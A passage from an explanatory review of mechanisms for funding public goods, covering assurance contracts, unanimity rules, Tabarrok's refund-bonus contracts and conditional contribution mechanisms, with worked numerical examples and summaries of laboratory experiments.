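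In the ten-agent game, the participants will go ahead whenever there are at least four of them, because each then gets back at least 1.2 for the unit it gives up. The result is the same as under a contract with a threshold of four, although nobody chose that threshold. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) proves that in games of this form, only the smallest group that profits from cooperating is stable, because a larger group can lose a member and still profit from continuing.

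Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in a simple public-goods model, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The model also has equilibria in which people take part at random. According to Healy's summary of the paper, the chance of an efficient outcome in these equilibria falls as the group grows. The ten-agent game behaves similarly. If every agent takes part with the same probability, that probability is about 14% in equilibrium, so four or more take part only about 4% of the time, and the average payoff is 1.03. With twenty agents and the same return of 0.3 per unit, the chance of four or more taking part falls to about 2%.

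Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, discuss two objections to Dixit and Olson's argument. The first is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so it is unclear why people could not coordinate on one. The second is that nobody can be kept from using the good, so its owners lack the clear property rights that the Coase theorem requires.

Their own example avoids both problems. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. But suppose family A refuses to take part, knowing that family B will buy a cable anyway and later sell it access for half its value. Family B then does best to buy the poor cable and gains 5, while family A gains 10. Family A refuses even though family B could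 legally shut it out, because once family B has bought the cable, both families gain from a sale.

This result depends on a family being able to ignore all offers while making none of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second part debatable. Their paper *Confining the Coase Theorem* uses a different model of contract negotiations, in which all "consistent" equilibria are efficient with two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all of these equilibria are still inefficient in some situations.

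People in laboratory experiments do somewhat better than Dixit and Olson predict. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports an experiment on their two-stage game. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory implies, particularly in larger groups. Letting people talk beforehand made little difference. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found results closer to the theory, since few people joined when the rules required members to do what was best for them jointly.

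### Requiring everyone

The obvious reply to Dixit and Olson is to adopt a binding rule, before anyone decides whether to take part, that the project goes ahead only if everyone joins. This raises the threshold from four agents to ten and makes every agent pivotal.

Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, shows that requiring everyone to contribute can help even when a project doesn't need everyone. People who contribute at random towards a lower threshold in equilibrium would be better off in an equilibrium where everyone must contribute and does, unless a single contributor is enough to meet the lower threshold. The additional contributions are wasted in his model, but failed attempts at free riding waste more. In the ten-agent game the additional units are useful, so the case for requiring all ten is stronger.

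McEvoy and colleagues tested thresholds on groups of ten people with the same kind of payoffs. With a threshold of three, agreements formed 96% of the time and had 4.3 members on average, so some people joined who weren't needed. With a threshold of six and a higher cost of contributing, agreements formed 62% of the time. In a third version, members also paid for an inspector, who checked each member with 80% probability and fined those who had not contributed. About 32% of members cheated, although the expected fine was larger than the gain from cheating. At a threshold of six, this version produced only 2.5 contributions per group. Requiring all ten to join significantly increased both the frequency of agreements and total contributions, while the rate of cheating stayed about the same.

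This supports requiring everyone to agree, at least in groups of ten. A screen helped the participants by showing how many others had already agreed, so the last few could see that the outcome depended on them. And the researchers set the threshold, so nine people who had agreed could not drop the tenth and try again.

### Walking away when nine have signed

Suppose nine agents have signed a contract that needs ten, and the tenth refuses. The contract lapses and each agent keeps its unit. But the nine could sign a new contract among themselves and earn 2.7 each instead of 1.0. The tenth agent knows that all nine would like to do this, and that it would earn 3.7 if they did.

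*Public Goods and the Justification for the State* objects that Schmidtz's unanimity clause stops the organiser from going ahead under the original contract, but not from writing a second one that leaves out whoever refused. A free rider could then pose as an honest holdout, Schmidtz's term for someone who really doesn't want the project at that price.

The threat to walk away can work even if the other agents might not carry it out. If the other nine would all sign the first contract, the tenth agent earns 3.0 by signing. If it refuses, it earns 3.7 if the nine sign a second contract among themselves and 1.0 if they don't. The tenth agent therefore gains by refusing only if it thinks the chance of a second contract is above 74%.

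The nine may not all sign the second contract, since each of them can now refuse in the same way. Suppose the organiser asks agents one at a time, drops anyone who refuses, and starts again with a contract that all the remaining agents must sign. Suppose also that delay doesn't reduce anyone's earnings and that every agent foresees what will follow. When four are left they all sign, because three could not profit. When five, six or seven are left, an agent does better by refusing. Further refusals will bring the number down to four, and it will earn 2.2 as an outsider, compared with 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1 if it signed. When eight are left they all sign, because each earns 2.4 by signing, which is more than 2.2. Two of the original ten therefore refuse and earn 3.4 each, and the total is 26 instead of 30.

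So allowing second attempts prevents unanimity here, but the group still does much better than with four signers. The review suggests that delay might deter a free rider, and in this example a small loss from delay is enough. If each failed attempt lowers every agent's payoff by slightly more than 0.2, the first agent to refuse would lose more than 0.4 over two failed attempts to gain 0.4, so all ten sign. But with nine agents on the list, the same delay would not stop one of them from refusing. The calculation also assumes that agents can reason correctly through a long series of hypothetical refusals, and that each trusts the others to do so.

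This problem is less severe for Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight. Nobody can buy a streetlight for 90% of its price, so if the money falls short the project stops by itself, though the others could still raise their offers and try again. In the ten-agent game, nine contributed units produce 27 units of benefit, and only the wording of the contract stops the agents from taking it. A credible rule therefore has to cover later agreements too, because signers who can't amend the original contract could still sign another. Each agent would have to bind itself not to contribute to the same project under any agreement that leaves out a member of the original list.

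Agents might accept such a restriction if they chose it together in advance. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let players vote on a minimum number of participants before deciding whether to join. In theory, players who care only about their own payoffs vote for an efficient minimum, and the coalition then forms. Players who dislike inequality may block an efficient coalition, or insist on a larger one to limit free riding. Behaviour in the laboratory was consistent with a model that includes such players.

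An honest holdout does more damage when the rule is more credible. If the tenth agent gets nothing from the project and will never sign, nine agents that have bound themselves to walk away lose 1.7 each, or 15.3 in total. Schmidtz would leave honest holdouts off the list if the organiser can identify them. If it can't, he thinks coercion may be necessary, but defenders of coercion would have to justify making some people pay for what others want. Dixit and Olson also turn to a form of coercion to restore efficiency.

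## Dominant assurance contracts: paying signers when the deal fails

A signer of an ordinary assurance contract gains nothing if the contract fails, and loses a little if signing took any effort or money. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) proposed paying signers when the contract fails. An organiser offers everyone in a group the same contract, which sets how many people have to sign, what each signer pays if that many do, and the refund bonus the organiser pays each signer if they don't. Someone who refuses pays nothing and gets no bonus, but still enjoys the public good if the others pay for it.

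His illustration is a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If the mayor promises to build it only if everybody helps, nobody can free ride, but a resident who expects a neighbour to stay at home has no reason to turn up either. The ten-agent game has the same weakness. When the contract needs all ten signatures and pays no bonus, 1,014 of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices are Nash equilibria, and the contract fails in all but one of them. (The other ten combinations are those in which a single agent refuses, since that agent would gain by signing.)

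### Why signing becomes dominant

Suppose the organiser adds a bonus of 0.1. The table shows an agent's payoffs when the contract needs ten signatures and when it needs nine.

| Other agents who sign | Ten needed: sign | Ten needed: refuse | Nine needed: sign | Nine needed: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

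If the contract needs all ten agents to sign, an agent that signs ends with 3.0 if the other nine sign and 1.1 if any of them refuses. An agent that refuses ends with 1.0 either way. Signing is now strictly dominant, so the only equilibrium is for all ten to sign. An agent doesn't have to predict the others' choices or trust them to reason well, because the bonus makes signing better even if the contract fails.

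The bonus only has to be larger than the cost of signing. When signing cost 0.01 and there was no bonus, an agent needed to think each of the others was at least 56% likely to sign. With a bonus of 0.1, a signer ends with 1.09 if the deal fails and 2.99 if it succeeds. Both are better than the 1.0 it gets by not signing, so it doesn't need to estimate whether the others will sign. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* summarizes a discussion after a talk by Tabarrok, in which a participant thought that a bonus adds little to a contract that already requires everyone to sign, because it makes agreement only slightly more likely and costs money when the contract fails. That seems right for signers who are already confident that the others will sign, but not for those who aren't.

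Even with the bonus, signing is dominant only if no second contract can follow the first. If the tenth agent refuses, the other nine might make a second contract without it. The tenth agent doesn't receive the bonus when it refuses, but it still gains by refusing if it thinks the chance of a second contract is above 74%.

### When fewer signatures are enough

If nine signatures are enough and nine other agents have signed, an agent gets 3.0 by signing and 3.7 by refusing. Signing is therefore no longer dominant, although it is still better in every other case.

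Tabarrok proves a weaker result for contracts that don't need every agent to sign. As long as the good is worth more to each signer than the price, exactly the required number sign and the contract succeeds in every equilibrium where agents don't choose at random. Nobody signing is not an equilibrium, because any agent could then collect the bonus by signing alone. The agents still have to settle who stays out. With ten agents and a threshold of nine, there are ten such equilibria, one for each possible free rider.

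Agents that can't settle this may choose at random, a case that Tabarrok sets aside. The bonus helps there too, at least at low thresholds. With a threshold of four in the ten-agent game, a bonus of 0.1 raises each agent's probability of signing from about 14% to about 24%, and the contract's chance of success from about 4% to about 21%. The contract still usually fails, and the organiser pays out 0.15 on average.

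Signing is again the dominant strategy, at any threshold, if the organiser can keep non-signers from using the good. Tabarrok's example is a bridge that only signers may cross. Someone who refuses to sign gets nothing, while a signer gets either the bonus or the use of the bridge for less than it is worth.

### Who pays the bonus

The organiser pays the bonus, but in the simplest version expects never to owe it. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising a payment that depositors then have no reason to claim. Since the bonus can be very small, an occasional mistake costs the organiser little. If one of the ten agents refuses by accident, the organiser owes the other nine 0.9 in total.

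In return, the organiser can charge for its services. An agent in the ten-agent game gains 2.0 when everyone contributes, so it would still sign if the organiser added a fee of 1.9. Tabarrok shows that an organiser who wants the largest profit requires everyone to sign and sets the price just below what the good is worth to each of them. This organiser makes a profit exactly when the good is worth more than it costs, so it produces the good when it should, but it keeps nearly all the gain. Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down, because offering a contract is cheap. The group would first have to agree on one of the competing organisers, which is a small coordination problem.

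All this assumes that the organiser knows what the good is worth to each agent. Tabarrok also studies the case in which each agent's valuation is private and the organiser knows only how valuations vary across the population. Each agent then signs if its valuation is above a cutoff that depends on the terms of the contract. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a large group and a good that costs nothing to produce, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to sign. It succeeds only half the time, even though the good would always be worth providing. The bonus has to be about as large as the price and the organiser often has to pay it, whereas with known valuations it can be tiny and is never paid.

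Success is more likely if valuations are similar. In Tabarrok's example with 100 agents whose valuations cluster around the average, the organiser does best to require all 100 signatures. (He gives the chance of success as over 99%, but his numbers imply something closer to 90%.)

An organiser that cares more about the project than about profit can buy a higher chance of success. An, Li and Liu (2017), in *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information*, study contracts that need every member of the group, again with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. For large groups in which each member's share of the cost stays the same, the chance of success approaches

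bonus / (bonus + pledge).

A bonus equal to the pledge therefore gives a 50% chance, and a bonus of twice the pledge gives 67%. The organiser pays the bonus to every signer when the contract fails, so the total cost grows with the size of the group.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

Tabarrok's agents can only sign or refuse. When people can offer any amount, the organiser needs a rule that rewards larger offers. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) makes each person's bonus proportional to their offer. He finds that competition for bonuses leads people to reach the target in equilibrium. He also finds that the right bonus can leave only one equilibrium, in which people pay in proportion to what the good is worth to them.

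Suppose the streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours, and each gets a bonus of 10% of his offer if the offers total less than 1. If the total is well below 1, either neighbour can earn a larger bonus by offering more, so low offers can't last. Once the total is close to 1, at least one neighbour has offered little enough that he would rather make up the difference and have the light. If the offers add up to exactly 1, a neighbour who has offered x gains 0.6 − x from the light, but could cut his offer slightly and collect a bonus of about 0.1x instead. He prefers the light only if x is at most 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The bonus therefore keeps either neighbour from paying more than about 0.545, whereas without it one could have paid 0.6 and the other 0.4.

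At a bonus of 20% the limit falls to 0.5, so the only remaining equilibrium is an equal split. At 30% it falls below 0.47, so the two payments cannot cover the cost of the light. Each neighbour would rather leave the total a penny short and collect about 0.15 from the organiser than pay 0.5 for something worth 0.6. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, state the general condition that in equilibrium people always fund the good and never collect the bonuses, as long as the bonuses on offer do not add up to more than the good's value minus its cost, which is 0.2 for the streetlight.

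### Laboratory results

The most detailed test is in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). Students in groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, and each knew only their own figure. They could contribute as often as they liked and watch the total rise, but they couldn't withdraw contributions. Two projects with different bonus rules were always open at once. Every project was worth more to its group than it cost.

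| Bonus | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonuses per project | Organiser's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29 | 21.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% of contributions in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 12.8 | 16.4 |

The last column assumes that a project costs 273 and that the organiser keeps anything it raises above this. Bonuses on all contributions helped the groups but cost the organiser most of its return. Limiting bonuses to the first minute restored the return to about its level without any bonus, and the gain of 1.0 is well within the margin of error. If the project costs only 250, the early bonus does somewhat better, with a return of 31.8 against 25.4. The difference in success between the two bonus schemes could also be due to chance.

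At least a third of the projects with bonuses failed, although in theory all of them should have succeeded. Timing seems to explain much of this. With bonuses on all contributions, 94% of projects reached a point where one person could have profited by paying the rest alone, compared with 65% without bonuses. But half of these projects reached that point with ten seconds or less left, and people then waited for each other to pay. With the early bonus, half reached it within the first 58 seconds.

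Smaller or narrower bonuses raised the success rate less. An early bonus of 10% raised it only to 49%, and a fixed bonus for the first five people to give at least 30 raised it to 48%. The summary of Tabarrok's talk gives the effect of any bonus as 20 percentage points, which overstates the effect of these two.

Zhi Li and Pengfei Liu, who also worked on the theoretical paper with An, tested bonuses with Stephen Swallow in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* (2017). Groups of five to seven people could buy up to six units of a public good, each costing 10 per person. Without bonuses, groups bought the first unit 80% of the time, the second 53% and the third 13%. When people who had offered at least 14 for a unit received a bonus of 14 if the group failed to buy it, these rates rose to 95%, 77% and 45%. A bonus of 10 did not significantly change the rates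 for the first two units.

Li and colleagues also tried the contract in a field pilot, asking people to help pay farmers to delay mowing a hayfield so that bobolinks could nest there. A bonus that was too large, or that required a large minimum contribution, could reduce participation or total giving. Li and colleagues are cautious about the pilot because the sample was small. In the first experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that people responded to bonuses broadly as predicted, but Li and colleagues read the results as showing that bonuses made no significant difference except in some special conditions.

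The newest experiment concerns owners who hold out when a developer needs to buy several neighbouring properties. Tabarrok describes it in *Breaking Ground* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post about his paper with Cason and Zubrickas. A sale went through only if the number of owners who agreed reached a threshold, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. In the second half of the sessions, paying a bonus to owners who had agreed to a failed sale increased the number of sales by 35%. Groups also reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

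In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), Tabarrok concluded from these laboratory tests that refund bonuses work. He presents them as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could determine the best level of public goods, because people gain by understating what the goods are worth to them. The evidence supports the narrower claim that bonuses help small groups pay for a project somebody has already chosen. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers made sure that every project was worth funding. Tabarrok's original paper addresses how to get people to contribute and explicitly leaves aside how to find out what they want.

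### Signing in the hope of failure

The main objection to refund bonuses is that they attract people who want the bonus and not the project. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* expected such people to be upset when the project went ahead and they lost their money, and thought some might try to sabotage it. A questioner at Tabarrok's talk asked about projects that shouldn't be funded but succeed because people want the bonus. Tabarrok agreed that this could happen and that others would then have to pay for something they didn't want. He suggested calling the bonus-seekers "force riders" and said the problem needed study.

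An and colleagues show that players may pledge only to collect the bonus. In their two-player model, the players need to raise 1, and anyone who pledges at least a set minimum gets a bonus equal to that minimum if the total falls short. If the minimum is 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which both players always pledge exactly 0.4, so they never reach the target and the organiser pays out 0.8 every time. A minimum of 0.5 prevents this because two minimum pledges are enough to succeed. The chance of success is then 50%, compared with 22% without a bonus. Raising the minimum further lowers the chance. Even at 0.5, an organiser who doesn't benefit from the project itself should expect to lose money.

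Bonuses can also draw money into bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) tested this in *Signaling Quality* with pairs of investors. A project went ahead only if both invested a dollar. A good project returned $3 to each investor and a bad one lost their money, while an investor who stayed out earned a safe $1.50. The bonus was $1, so even an investor who was certain that the project would not go ahead would have done better with the safe option. When a computer assigned bonuses at random, they carried no information about quality, yet pairs funded 21% of the bad projects with a bonus and only 6% of those without one.

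Results were better when the project's owner, who knew its quality, decided whether to offer a bonus. Owners offered one for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, since a bad project is more likely to fail and the owner must then pay the bonus. Pairs funded 46% of good projects, up from 18% with random bonuses, but only 13% of bad ones. This suggests that organisers should pay the bonus themselves. If a platform or charity pays it for every project, the bonus no longer shows that the organiser expects to succeed.

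### Agents that can wait until the last second

Software agents could recalculate their odds throughout a campaign and sign a millisecond before the deadline, so a design that relies on people being slow or uncertain may not work on agents.

The safest design for such agents seems to be the simplest one, in which every agent on a list either signs or refuses and only signers get the bonus. An agent can make this contract fail by refusing, but it then gives up its own bonus. Two agents could agree that one will refuse and share the other's bonus, but with a bonus of 0.1 their combined payoff would be 2.1 instead of 6.0. They would gain only if the bonus exceeded 4.0, and with any bonus below 2.0, every signer is better off if the contract succeeds than if it fails. Acting faster than the others gives no advantage, because signing is the best choice at every moment and nobody else can sign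 in an agent's place. The list must be reliable, since an owner with several false identities could use one to refuse and the others to collect bonuses.

An agent that gets nothing from the project is harder to deal with. If it signs and the contract succeeds, it loses its unit and ends with 0, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of failure is above 91%. A person would rarely be so sure. But an agent that can see the other signatures might notice, just before the deadline, that another signature is still missing, and sign to collect the 0.1 bonus at almost no risk. Limiting the bonus to early signers would stop this, because the agent would have to commit while the others still had time to sign. The organiser could also hide the signatures until the deadline, but honest signers would then lose information that helps them coordinate.

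Designs that let agents choose how much to offer are easier to exploit, because an agent can offer slightly too little to fund the project and still collect the bonus. A minimum pledge works as well against software as against people, provided the minimum pledges add up to the target. A limit on the total bonus does too, but the organiser has to know roughly what the project is worth to the group. In the 2021 experiment, the bonuses on a failed project always came to less than 60, while every project was worth at least 169 more than it cost. An organiser working with unfamiliar agents may not have that margin.

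Early bonuses would probably do less to prevent the rush at the end. The students' contributions jumped just before the first minute ended, and faster agents could all wait for that instant. They would still have the second minute to make up any shortfall. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) proposes bonuses that increase with the contribution and shrink over time, so that there is no single moment to wait for. But an agent cares about the bonus only to the extent that it expects failure. If it puts the chance of failure at 1%, losing a bonus of 0.1 costs it 0.001 on average, so even a slight chance that someone else will pay its share is enough reason to wait.

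When a project with bonuses on all contributions failed in the 2021 experiment, it fell short of its target by 29 on average, while the organiser owed about 54 in bonuses. Paying the missing 29 would have been cheaper, so organisers might be tempted to do so. But agents that anticipate this would offer less from the start and leave the organiser to pay the difference.

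## When agents have different thresholds

The ten agents in the running example all have the same payoffs, so each gains from joining an agreement only if it has at least four members. Agents with different payoffs need agreements of different sizes. An agent that gets 0.6 from every contributed unit gains as soon as two agents contribute, while one that gets 0.18 needs six contributors. An agent with the usual return of 0.3 also needs six if contributing costs it 1.5 instead of 1.

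Agents with identical payoffs may still want different thresholds because they expect different things of their partners. An agent that thinks each partner has a 70% chance of delivering needs an agreement with five members to come out ahead on average, and a cautious agent might ask for more members. People's thresholds may depend less on their interests. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* lists confusion about the game and anchoring on irrelevant numbers among the possible reasons people in experiments contribute more when others do.

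A unanimous agreement works badly when there are such differences, because a single agent that gets nothing from the contributed units will refuse and block the other nine. The organiser could lower the threshold to nine, but only if it knows that exactly one such agent exists. If there are two, a threshold of nine also fails, and if there are none, it lets one agent free-ride.

### Letting each agent state its own threshold

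*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) lets each agent choose its own threshold. Each agent states a number k, which means "I am willing to contribute if at least k agents contribute in total", counting itself. In a group of six, an agent that states 1 always contributes, and one that states 7 never does. The mechanism then finds the largest number m for which at least m agents stated m or less, and those agents contribute. This is a simple case of Heitzig's general mechanism, with each agent contributing either one unit or nothing.

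Suppose six agents state thresholds of 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 7.

| Contributors needed (k) | Agents that stated k or less | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 5 | No |

Four agents contribute, and the agents that stated 6 and 7 keep their units. A unanimous agreement would have produced no contributions, because the last agent never contributes. Starting with no contributors and adding agents as their thresholds were met would also have produced none, because no agent is willing to contribute alone.

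In an ordinary assurance contract, an organiser chooses the threshold, and one that doesn't know what the project is worth to people can easily set it too high. Reischmann (2015) points out in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* that in this mechanism the threshold comes from the agents' own messages and can change when those messages change.

### Starting from everyone or from nobody

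In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied processes that start with no one taking part. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs no others, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd is almost identical.

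Reischmann and Oechssler's rule would give the same result for both crowds. If all 100 people take part, each has 99 others, which is as many as anyone needs, so the largest consistent set is the whole crowd.

Under this rule, one refusal can still make almost everyone drop out. If the person who needs one other refuses altogether, 99 people are left and the one who needs 99 others drops out. Then the one who needs 98 drops out, and so on until only the first person remains. If the person who needs 99 others refuses instead, the remaining 99 all still take part. Losing agents with low thresholds therefore harms a group most, because the others' conditions depend on them.

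### How repeated play can reach an efficient outcome

Choosing the largest consistent set doesn't ensure that agents state useful thresholds. As in Heitzig's general mechanism, good and bad outcomes can both be Nash equilibria. In one equilibrium of the ten-agent game, all ten agents state 10 and contribute. In another, four state 4 and contribute while the other six refuse. In a third, all ten refuse.

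Reischmann therefore looks at what happens when the same agents use the mechanism repeatedly. He starts from better-response dynamics, in which an agent changes its message only if the new one would leave it no worse off, assuming the others repeat theirs. This rule alone predicts little, because many messages lead to the same outcome and agents could drift between them.

He also requires messages to be unexploitable, meaning that whatever the others state next, the agent never has to contribute in an outcome that is worse for it than the current one. In his example, five agents each get 0.4 per contributed unit and have stated thresholds of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 6. The first four contribute and get 1.6 each. If the first agent lowers its threshold to 3, the same four still contribute. But the second agent can then refuse and get 2.2, while the three that still contribute get 1.2 each. Stating 3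 was therefore exploitable, and the first agent could have prevented this by staying at 4.

Agents that follow both rules can escape a poor outcome. Suppose four agents in the ten-agent game contribute and get 1.2 each, while the other six get 2.2. Any of the six can state a threshold of 10 without being exploited, because it would contribute only if all ten did, and it would then get 3.0. Nothing changes if only one of them does this, but all six may eventually state 10 in the same round, and then everybody contributes. The original four raise their thresholds to 10 as well, since others could now exploit a lower one. After that, any agent that refused to contribute would reduce its own payoff to 1.0.

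Reischmann proves that the outcomes that last under these rules are exactly those that are Pareto efficient and better than no contributions for every agent that benefits from the project. Pareto efficient means that no change could help one agent without hurting another. These conditions are weaker than requiring the highest total payoff. In the ten-agent game, any outcome with seven or more contributors meets them. If seven contribute, the other three get 3.1 each, more than the 3.0 they would get under full cooperation, so they have no reason to join. The total is then 24 instead of 30, still more than the 18 produced by a fixed threshold of four.

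Not every agent has to make its contribution conditional on unanimity. If three of Reischmann's five agents state a threshold of 5 and the other two offer to contribute unconditionally, neither of those two gains by leaving, because the first three would then stop contributing.

### Why agents need two statements

An agent that can vary the size of its contribution has a harder problem. Suppose each of Reischmann's five agents offers 0.1 units if the total reaches 0.5. Each gets a payoff of 1.1, compared with 2.0 if they all gave a full unit. If one agent instead offers 1 unit if the total reaches 5, its condition fails. The other four offers add up to only 0.4, so their conditions fail too, and everyone's payoff drops to 1.0. If the agent offers 0.2 units without asking for more in return, the others still give 0.1 each and its payoff falls to 1.04. Any change it makes either lowers its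 payoff or lets the others exploit it, so the group stays where it is.

The agent can solve this by keeping "0.1 if the total reaches 0.5" and adding a second statement, "1 if the total reaches 5". The old statement protects the existing agreement, and the new one has no effect until the other agents make matching offers. In the version where agents give one unit or nothing, a single statement is enough, because contributors cannot give more and agents who give nothing have no contribution to protect.

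*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), a preliminary paper from January, extends this idea to a much wider class of games. The extension requires only that contributions never hurt the other players, and that some outcome is better than an existing Nash equilibrium for everyone who cares about what the others do. The class includes Stag Hunt and games in which a contribution has several parts, such as a country's emission cuts, research spending and ban on deforestation.

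In each round, every player submits two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much in total". The mechanism looks for outcomes that match at least one statement from every player. If there are several, it picks one at random. If there are none, everyone gets the existing equilibrium for that round. A player who gains nothing from the others can offer to contribute zero whatever they do, which leaves the rest free to reach an agreement.

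The mechanism then replaces each player's two statements with a description of what just happened. If five agents have just given 0.1 each, each agent's statements become "0.1 if the others give at least 0.4". The players see only these adjusted statements, and can submit new ones in the next round. If a player had offered to contribute in return for less than the others gave, their adjusted statement requires the full amount the others gave. The adjustment makes the unexploitable message the default, and it never obliges anyone to give more than they just gave.

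Oechssler proves in two steps that the group eventually reaches an efficient outcome. First, once an outcome is better than the existing equilibrium for everyone who cares, no later round makes anyone worse off, because withdrawing would return the whole group to that equilibrium and accepting a worse outcome would be exploitable. Second, from any inefficient outcome, there is some chance that all the players add a statement describing the same improvement and that the mechanism picks it. Because the number of outcomes is finite, these improvements eventually lead to an efficient one.

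"Eventually" could mean a very long time. If an improvement needs ten agents, and each has a 10% chance of adding the right statement in a given round, all ten will do so together about once in ten billion rounds. Agents would probably do better to aim for an obvious target, such as everyone giving everything. Oechssler acknowledges that the process may be slow and suggests that, when contributions are single numbers, the largest matching outcome be picked instead of a random one.

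The proof also depends heavily on players being short-sighted. They assume that everyone else will repeat the adjusted statements, and they never accept a loss now for a gain later. In the ten-agent game with seven contributors, each contributor gets 2.1. One of them could demand that all ten contribute, which would end the agreement and lower its payoff by 1.1 in that round. If the three free riders then gave in, it would gain 0.9 in every later round and recover its loss after two. But the free riders might hold out too, hoping that the seven would back down. Oechssler's theorem doesn't cover such a contest. He defends the assumption with experiments in which people behave short-sightedly, but software agents may plan further ahead.

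### Laboratory results

Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015) tested the one-statement version on 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, each person either kept 10 points or put them into a project that paid every member 6 points for each contribution. In some groups, everyone had these payoffs and knew it. In others, each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and people knew only their own payoffs. The table gives contribution rates over the last ten rounds, excluding the people who got nothing.

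| Valuations | Stated thresholds | Voluntary giving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93% | 60% |
| Unequal | 81% | 53% |

When valuations were equal, contributions began at similar levels under both systems, then fell under voluntary giving but held steady or rose in groups that stated thresholds. Almost everyone who got nothing from the project refused to contribute, which was in their interest, but the others still cooperated. Groups with at least one such person started lower but reached high contribution rates in the second half. In these groups, an agreement that required unanimity would have failed every time.

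In the unequal groups, some people tried to free ride in the last rounds, and cooperation often collapsed completely because the others' contributions depended on theirs. About 75% of outcomes in these groups were efficient, compared with 92% in the equal groups. The difference may be due to uncertainty as much as inequality, since people in the unequal groups also didn't know one another's payoffs.

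The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than the messages that led to them. Of the 20 groups that used thresholds, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. Reischmann and Oechssler's 2018 article, which describes the same design, also reports that every stable outcome matched the prediction. But only about half of the messages were unexploitable better responses, and people with unequal valuations showed no sign of learning to send more of them. One explanation is that a few careful members can protect a whole group, as in the example with two unconditional contributors.

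Results were more mixed when people could choose how much to give. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) let each person make two statements. When people knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient and contributions were significantly higher than under voluntary giving. When they didn't, contributions held up over time, but voluntary giving did equally well. People who could make only one statement contributed less in the early rounds and about as much later on. The second statement therefore seems to raise contributions sooner, but people did not get stuck without it, although the theory suggests they could.

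*Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) tested a unanimous agreement on 24 groups of four students with equal valuations. Each student had 20 points a round, and every point contributed earned each member 0.4 points. If all four agreed, each contributed a fixed amount. Otherwise, each contributed the amount they had chosen in case the agreement failed. Of the 12 groups whose agreement required all 20 points, 10 reached it in more than half of the rounds, compared with 5 of the 12 groups whose agreement required 10 points.

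The smaller agreement paid each student 26 points instead of 32. Some students refused it and offered more than 10 points on their own, probably to show that they wanted a better deal. Students also learned to protect themselves by agreeing but giving nothing if the agreement failed. More than half did this by the tenth round, up from about a fifth or less at the start.

These students had no reason to disagree about whether the project was worthwhile, so the experiment provides little evidence about vetoes. Older experiments are less favourable to unanimity. In 1988, Banks and colleagues compared two ways of funding public goods, each with and without a unanimity rule. According to Reischmann's summary, the rule seemed to lower contributions overall.

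Oechssler and the economist Georg Weizsäcker have also tried a conditional promise outside the laboratory, in a fundraiser for Ukraine. Each donor chose a number X and promised to give X euros if at least X people promised X euros or more. It raised more than €60,000, though there was no ordinary appeal to compare it with.

### Three unequal countries

Differences between members also limit what an agreement can ask of them. In an example from *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, three countries can cut their emissions. Each country's welfare is

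welfare = b × total cuts − (own cut)² / (2c),

where b is the climate damage the country avoids per unit of cuts and c is higher if cutting is cheaper. The values of b are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the values of c are 2, 1 and 1.5. The table compares having no agreement with the cuts that give the highest total welfare.

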